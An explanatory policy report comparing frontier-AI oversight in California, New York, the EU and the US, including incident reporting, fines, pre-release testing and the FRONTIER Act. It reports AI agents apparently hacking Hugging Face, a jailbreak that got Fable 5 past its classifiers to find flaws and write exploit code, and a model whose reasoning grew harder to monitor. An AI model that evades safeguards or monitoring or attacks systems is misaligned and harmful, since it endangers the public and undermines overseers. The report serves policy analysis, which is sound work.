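Outsiders can't easily learn how companies are complying with the less public duties. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised annual figures on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. SB 53 doesn't require an annual report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never find out how many companies send them or what standard they meet.

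### Suing under older laws

California's first large case against a frontier developer rests on laws other than SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The case followed the break-in at Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and none of the main press accounts lists SB 53 as a ground.

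The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants court orders changing how OpenAI operates and requiring it to surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). But the civil penalty he seeks is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so he would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

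Taking away the profits matters more. If a court takes back the whole gain g and adds a fine f, lying doesn't pay when

p × (g + f) > g.

If officials catch half of all lies, the fine must still exceed the gain to deter lying. Kestrel's developer would have to face a fine of more than $60 million on top of the $60 million it hands back. This is easier to reach than $120 million, but it would still take more than 24,000 violations at $2,500 each.

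The lawsuit also gives the state a way to obtain evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. He complains that OpenAI replied with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies obstructing him and says it briefed his office several times.

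The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI's own disclosures to the state, and doesn't mean that there were 80 separate cyberattacks. An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report, says that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI disclosed about three times as many incidents in response to an investigator's questions as it had chosen to publish. No court has yet ruled on any of Bonta's allegations, and OpenAI objects that he has singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

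In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), the law professor Daniel Ho says that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not being settled before trial. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the break-in, a precaution that would be less necessary if the reporting laws already required the company to keep them.

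A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to check a company's claims, but it can be more thorough than any review SB 53 provides for, because a court can compel the company to hand over the logs. The state has to suspect something first, though, and in this case it took a public break-in at another company to start the investigation.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the state's attorney general enforces the penalties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus around this approach and also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Illinois has gone further by adding an annual independent audit.

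New York requires an incident report within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If the developer of Kestrel identified a reportable incident at noon on 1 March, it would have until noon on 4 March to tell New York and until 16 March to tell California. After three days the developer may not know how the incident began or whether it is over, so the New York report will often be incomplete. An incomplete report seems acceptable if officials mainly want to warn other companies or preserve evidence. A report written on the fifteenth day should explain more, but an agent loose on the internet could do a lot of damage before then.

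New York also requires large developers to register with the state. This is far from prior approval, since registration involves no judgement about a model, but it gives officials a list of the companies that should be filing reports. California has no such list. Each company works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and if it wrongly concludes that it hasn't, it publishes nothing and officials may not notice. By January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of who is covered, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

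## The European Union: notification, model reports and later evaluation

The European Union learns which companies its rules cover from the companies themselves. Its main AI law, the AI Act, requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission must keep a public list of models it considers to pose systemic risk. Its AI Office receives the developers' reports, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines.

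### Notification before the run ends

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to give notice within two weeks of the day its model crosses the threshold, or of the day "it becomes known" that the model will. The second date is usually earlier. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer should estimate the run's total compute before training starts, and the two weeks begin with that estimate. If they began only when the model crossed the threshold, notice of Kestrel's planned run might arrive three weeks into training, because the run would pass 10^25 after about a week.

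This estimate is a forecast based on the planned chips, time and utilisation, and the developer must record the assumptions behind it. Unlike the proposed American rule, the guidelines explicitly leave out calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. If the forecast is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking the total, even after release. A model planned at 8 × 10^24 operations would cross the threshold if the developer later added 2.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning.

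A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because it reasons that a model that needs them still poses the risk. Kestrel is at 14 times the threshold, so its developer would find it hard to argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

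If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can add the model to the regime and fine the developer, whose duties then date from the day the model qualified. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, such as a small one that has learned from a much stronger model. The scientific panel that advises the Commission can prompt a designation with a formal alert. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Designation partly makes up for the weakness of compute as a measure of danger, but someone has to notice the model first, and the extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the developer.

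### Signing the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, but it gives little detail on how. Independent experts supplied that detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part relevant here.

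OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed this chapter and Meta has declined to sign it, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR. The Commission also lists Microsoft and the French company Mistral as signatories to the Code, according to the Arabic news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab 48, 2026).

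Meta has the same legal duties as the others. Under the guidelines, a company that hasn't signed must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code and accounting for any gaps. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out. Signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, which the Commission reserves for formal technical standards that are still to come.

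### The sequence of reports

Suppose Kestrel is its developer's first model above the European threshold. The developer estimates the compute on 1 March 2027, notifies the Commission on 15 March and releases the model on 1 September. The Code then sets these deadlines:

| Document | Deadline | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | The company approves it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release | 12 April 2027 |
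| Copy of the framework for the AI Office | Five business days after the company approves it | 19 April |
| Model report | By release | 1 September |
| Model report, if late | Up to 15 business days after release, with an interim report "without delay" | 22 September |
| Regular update | At least every six months for the company's most capable models | 1 March 2028 |

The framework must define tiers of risk in measurable terms, describe the safeguards for each tier, and forecast when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The AI Office receives the full text and any new version within five business days of the company approving it, whereas California allows 30 days to publish a material change.

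In the model report, the developer has to justify in detail why Kestrel's risks are acceptable and state what would make that justification fail. The report must include every test result relevant to the risks and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more examples. These examples are much better evidence than a summary because an official can see what Kestrel did in a test.

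The developer may send the full report late only if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any information that changes the general picture of risk, such as a training method that makes models much more capable. The test results can be sent later, so the AI Office may have the developer's conclusion for up to three weeks without most of the evidence for it.

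If the developer trains Kestrel further, it must reassess the risks and complete the new report before releasing the changed version. It must also update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" if an incident or a better test undermines the original justification. California has no equivalent rule for a report that was honest but turns out to be wrong. The six-monthly update isn't necessary if the model hasn't changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

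Outside evaluators must test each new model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must not depend financially on the developer, and any reports they write go to the AI Office with the model report, as far as confidentiality allows. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. The developer chooses the evaluators but must explain its choice. After release, the developer must give outside researchers free access to Kestrel, including a version with as few safeguards as possible. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

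For a serious incident, the deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

A developer that found out on 1 March that thieves had copied Kestrel's weights would therefore have to tell the AI Office by 6 March, even if nobody had been hurt. In California, it would have to report the theft only if someone had been hurt. Under the Code, the developer must also send an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. It must keep the relevant records for at least five years, which closes much of the gap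 that LaRoche found in the American state laws.

The public sees less than it does in California. A signatory only has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside group like the Midas Project might therefore depend on the AI Office to compare the full documents.

### Receipt without approval

The AI Office receives model reports, but the Code does not allow it to approve them or delay a release while it reads them. On timing, the Office decides only whether a developer has acted in good faith and may send the report late. In the Code, a "confirmed" framework or model report is one for which the company has completed its own internal approvals.

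The developer also decides whether Kestrel's risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has promised not to proceed with training, internal use or release until it has reduced them. But the model report is due only at release, so before then the AI Office may know little more about Kestrel than its compute estimate and the company's general framework. The guidelines encourage developers to talk to the AI Office informally during training, which could help, but a developer can decline.

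An unread report can reduce the scrutiny of later models. A developer may treat Kestrel as a "safe reference model" once it has completed its own assessment and the AI Office has received the report, provided there are no other reasonable grounds to doubt Kestrel's safety. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation of a later model if that model scores no higher than Kestrel on the relevant benchmarks and has no known difference that materially increases the risk. A mistake about Kestrel could therefore carry over to later models. If Kestrel loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

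### The powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. It now has four main powers:

- under Article 91, to request documents and other information;
- under Article 92, to evaluate a model itself;
- under Article 93, to request corrective measures, including new safeguards or a recall of the model from the market;
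- under Article 101, to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This deadline seems to apply even if the developer retrains the model, because the Commission still treats it as the same model.

The fines are far larger than California's. Kestrel's developer, with turnover of €50 billion, could owe €1.5 billion. If it gained €60 million by hiding a failed test and releasing a month early, that fine would deter the lie if the chance of punishment was above 4%. The maximum does less to deter smaller companies. A developer with turnover below €2 billion would face a fine of at most €60 million, so it would at worst break even by telling the same lie.

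Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a developer can also be liable for the full fine if it ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation. The breach must be intentional or negligent. Officials can also search premises and interview people, but Mondaq describes those powers only for AI systems, such as a chatbot a developer builds on its own model.

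Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine.

### One doubtful report, from release to correction

Suppose Kestrel's developer puts the risk of cyberattacks in a low tier in its model report because the model completed only four of 50 hacking tasks. But in three of the five sample transcripts, Kestrel refuses to start, and the developer counted these refusals as failures. An official can't tell from the report whether Kestrel was unable to do the tasks or only refused to, and a user who got past its refusals might find it highly capable.

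If nobody at the AI Office notices the problem, an employee could report it through the office's anonymous whistleblower tool. A company that builds products on Kestrel could also complain under Article 89. A campaign group couldn't use the general complaints tool, which excludes complaints about model developers' duties, according to Help Net Security.

The Code sets a deadline for the full report, but the guidelines set no time limits for the Commission's later steps. The other durations in this table are assumptions.

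| Step | Time | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases Kestrel and sends the full report late | 15 business days | 22 September 2027 |
| An official reads the report and asks for more transcripts | 2 weeks | 6 October |
| The Commission requests information under Article 91 and studies the answer | 6 weeks | 17 November |
| The AI Office arranges access and tests Kestrel under Article 92 | 6 weeks | 29 December |
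| The Commission hears the developer and requests measures under Article 93 | 4 weeks | 26 January 2028 |

The table's estimate of six weeks for the request is probably optimistic, since the Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026 and was still reviewing the replies on 11 October. The estimate for the evaluation includes the Code's 20 business days of testing and two weeks to arrange access.

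Correction would come 147 days after release, and a fine could take longer. The European Chemicals Agency is slower still and can take a year just to draft a decision. If an unsafe model does its harm evenly over the first year, correction after 147 days could prevent at most 60% of it. The earlier example of when approval is worth the delay assumed 40%. But harm from a model with strong hacking skills might come early, while its victims are still unprepared. A recall would also achieve little if the developer had published the weights.

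The first step may be the slowest. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, even though they assumed that the chapter would apply to only five to 15 companies. If the number of models above the threshold grows as quickly as these experts and Bertuzzi expected, officials may take much longer than two weeks to get to Kestrel's report.

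### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers within a month, when it sent requests for information. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

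Mondaq divides the requests into two groups. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second group went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

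Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, although the title might suggest that a reply was voluntary, as it is when the AI Office sends a simple request about an AI system.

In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's figure of more than 30, however, refers to the requests about training data, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen said the EU had adequate tools to deal with AI systems that escape human control.

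The requests show that the Commission is willing to ask for evidence without waiting for a scandal at each company, but they are not findings that a company has broken the law. Neither account mentions an evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine, so the later steps in Kestrel's example remain untested in public.

### Developers' own definitions

The Code leaves some of the most important judgements to the companies. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers still partly define the key terms of the rules the AI Office is enforcing. Developers decide what counts as safe, which test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they can present these decisions as purely technical.

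One of her examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is more cautious than counting them as failures, as Kestrel's developer did. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and report very different results.

In the same document, OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and relied mainly on Astra's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Better tests could measure the change more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much was acceptable. Martino Lena also points out that Anthropic withheld pre-release access to a new model from the British government's AI Security Institute days before the company's chief executive committed it to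 admitting outside evaluators. Either decision may have been reasonable, but each company was able to decide for itself.

The Code requires every signatory to assess the same four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also use the best available methods to bring out what a model can do, and that requirement would give the AI Office a good reason to challenge Kestrel's score. But the Code doesn't set the highest acceptable probability of a catastrophe, so a developer could follow every procedure and still set its own limit too high.

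Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make such choices. Each company would state what it had decided at each point and why, and officials could see which companies differed from the rest. Companies would still make their own decisions. This seems a useful and fairly easy improvement, because an official who knew how each company counted refusals could compare their scores. It would help less with a choice that all the companies make the same way, since none of them would stand out.

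Hungary has proposed a more intrusive change, to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A team that watched Kestrel's hacking test could have questioned the treatment of refusals the same day, months before a formal evaluation. It might also see what the model did in internal use, when no model report is due. But the EU would have to find the specialists, and companies would worry about the security of their weights and trade secrets. The team would also need its own standard for acceptable risk or the authority to challenge the developer's.

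## The United States in 2026: government review before release

The European Commission might need months to correct a faulty model report, but in June 2026 a letter from the US government led Anthropic to take two models off the market the same day. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. By the end of the month, his administration had also persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of a model.

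### Executive Order 14409

American officials were already testing some models before release. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it versions with weakened safeguards, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Governments and banks had become more worried since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

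Trump backed away from a first draft of the order in May. Tom's Hardware reports that the draft would have given the government access for 90 days before release. The draft also ruled out licensing, but Gizmodo cites a report that Trump's adviser David Sacks warned him a voluntary scheme might become mandatory. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, designates models above a certain threshold as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator.

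Testing for a dangerous skill is more direct than counting operations, and could catch a small model that has learned from a stronger one. But the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside it. Unlike with a compute threshold, a developer also can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for covered models. A developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to use it early. The government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer planned to give the model to those partners. If Kestrel's developer gave officials access on 1 September, its partners could start using the model on 1 October. The order sets no date for public release, which may come later.

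Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", which is narrower than a ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws and says that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to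 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards). They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

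Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model. If these results are right, switching off Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. But the results come from Anthropic, which wanted Fable 5 switched back on, and the government's letter contained no evidence to compare them with.

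Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

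Press accounts give other dates. Fortune (2026) puts the restoration two weeks after the controls began, and Tech Jack Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrects its own earlier report that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June. Anthropic's dated statements show that the controls lasted 18 days and that the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

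### GPT-5.6, 24 June to 9 July

OpenAI had been discussing its next model with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of government had tested and approved it. The next day, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

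On Friday 26 June, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6, whose most powerful version is called Sol. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI admitted around 20 organisations. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear each customer first, although OpenAI described the process as supplying names and receiving feedback.

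OpenAI's own tests had placed Sol below "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework. Sol had found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, but had not built a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, which was one reason it gave for releasing Sol in phases.

During the preview, CAISI did more testing and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced a public launch for that Thursday, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) confirms the general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but didn't say what they were, as Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman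 says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*

### Was this licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government had taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but says the administration was deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. It also sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to other companies. In its view, OpenAI's agreement to wait was not really voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight.

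Roytburg and Nolan quote two people outside the think tank who used similar terms. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and now a critic of it, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers.

After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official said the executive order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates section 3(c). Lutnick's account of the Anthropic case is hard to reconcile with the White House's position. He wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's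 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 without waiting for permission, so this was not a case of prior approval. The government restricted the model afterwards, and Anthropic could not serve foreign users again until officials agreed. This was closer to a product recall in which the company needs approval to resume sales. The directive did not cover American users, so a developer that could verify nationality might have kept serving them.

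The release of GPT-5.6 looks much more like prior approval. OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June, but officials asked it to wait. The public got the model after the officials had finished testing it. Nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. It had reason to fear export controls, but it had also been cooperating before Anthropic received its letter, and it gave its own safety reasons for a phased release.

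"De facto licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how GPT-5.6 reached the public. It is less clear that every later model would need permission, since one company's decision to comply doesn't establish a rule. Companies may still act as if there were one. The law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026).

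Neither company opposed government review itself. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process. OpenAI said that the preview arrangement should not become the "long-term default". Yet on the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI had called for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder notes that compulsory tests would favour large, well-funded companies, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons.

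### What a formal approval system would have added

In the approval and registration systems described earlier, companies can usually find out what the regulator wants and what to do if they disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI had much less information on either point.

| Feature | Example from a formal system | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The FAA's list of requirements for a new aircraft | None | None |
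| Deadline | 180 days for a drug application under the 1962 law | None | None; Altman hoped for a "couple of weeks" |
| Written reasons | A chemicals agency decision that lists the missing data | A letter without specifics, and evidence given verbally | None published |
| Appeal | The chemicals agency's Board of Appeal | None offered publicly; Anthropic negotiated | None offered publicly; OpenAI negotiated |

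These gaps matter most when a company suspects that officials are treating it unfairly. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The think tank acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but without criteria or reasons, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one. The think tank wants Congress to define a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act also address this area.

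*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a time limit on the review, after which the developer could release the model. To delay the release further, the government would have to name a legal power and explain its decision. In effect, this would turn the framework into a waiting period. Kestrel's developer could plan on a 1 October release unless it received an objection. As with the deemer clauses in insurance, a model might be cleared because an overworked agency didn't review it in time.

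De Mooy also wants written reasons, appeals to a separate authority, and yearly public figures on how many models officials reviewed and how long the reviews took. None of this would require the government to publish its tests.

The government has good reason to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and stay below the threshold. Detailed questions might also show attackers which methods worry the government most. But these reasons don't justify keeping the deadline or the appeals procedure secret. De Mooy points out that the American government has long published export limits for encryption and computer hardware while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

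Secrecy also prevents anyone outside government from measuring how often the reviews are wrong. German scientists could count faults in thousands of chemical dossiers that the European agency had already accepted, but a similar study of the AI reviews would need a list of the models reviewed and the results. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

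### The August framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August companies met officials to go over the document, and Fortune (2026) reports that those attending agreed to the arrangement.

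Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). It applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with limited access and a log of everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they planned to release. That makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix a serious problem before launch.

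Officials from several parts of government would take part in the review, which could bring in more expertise but leaves open who would settle disagreements. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had already clashed over the administration's response to AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The framework excludes models with published weights, although the earlier comparison of approval and filing showed that review before release is most valuable for these models. Excluding them makes more sense if they are less capable than the best closed models and remain so.

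By September, even the participants were unsure of the details. The White House had shown companies the final document without letting them scan or photograph it, so they were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Axios' sources said that the document had no process for publicly reporting incidents and that companies still didn't know how to start a review or who would carry it out. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished on 10 September.

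### How fast and how costly a withdrawal can be

Fable 5 was on the market for three days before the government acted, whereas the European procedure took 147 days in the earlier example. If an unsafe model's harm is spread evenly over a year, withdrawing it after three days prevents about 99% of that harm, compared with the 40% assumed in the earlier formula for correction after an audit.

Filing looks considerably better if correction prevents 99% of the harm in the cases that audits catch. With the same invented figures, approval is then worth a 30-day delay only if an unsafe release would cause more than about $57 billion of harm, up from $15 billion.

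Three days is an optimistic assumption, though. The government acted so quickly because researchers at another company had found a problem and written it up. Officials had helped to test the safeguards before launch, so a formal review might well have missed the same jailbreak. Withdrawing a model also can't undo what users have already learned from it. Someone who had used Fable 5 on its first day to find a new flaw in a bank's software would still have known about the flaw after the model went offline. The directive wouldn't have stopped thieves who had copied the weights from using them, either.

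Most of the harm fell on people who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses that had built it into their products lost access without warning, although they could switch to an older model if their software allowed it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says businesses may also have to control which of their foreign employees can use a restricted model, even indirectly through an automated tool.

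Withdrawing some models after release can still cost less than reviewing every model in advance. At $2 million a day, a 30-day review costs Kestrel's developer $60 million per release. Suppose officials instead withdraw one release in ten, for 19 days each time. That averages 1.9 days of lost service per release, so withdrawals would be the more expensive policy only if a day offline cost more than about $32 million, or 16 times as much as a day's delay. A sudden loss of service probably does cost more than a late launch, but 16 times as much is a large difference.

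The comparison assumes that officials withdraw the right models. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if applied as a standard, because every company's safeguards have similar weaknesses. Officials could reduce such mistakes by comparing what a reported jailbreak makes possible with what older models can already do before they withdraw access. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on that basis, along with how many kinds of attack they allow, how much skill they take to use and how easily someone could find them.

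## The FRONTIER Act and other mandates for recurring independent audits

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), six weeks after a government letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The bill would set legal conditions for such interventions. Developers could train and release models without anyone's approval. Private auditors would check the larger developers at regular intervals, and the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

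The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that the two representatives published on 4 June. They split the draft up because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

### Filing without approval

The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California, then divides developers into classes by their revenue and their spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Each class also has the duties of the classes above it in the table.

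| Class | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Disclosure statement, published framework, summaries of internal-use risk, yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) at least every six months |

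A company must meet both financial tests to enter a class. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model for its own research and sold nothing would therefore not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor, although internal use is one of the risks the bill addresses. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would prevent officials from gradually extending the law to small companies, but they also couldn't lower the thresholds if better algorithms made dangerous models cheaper to train.

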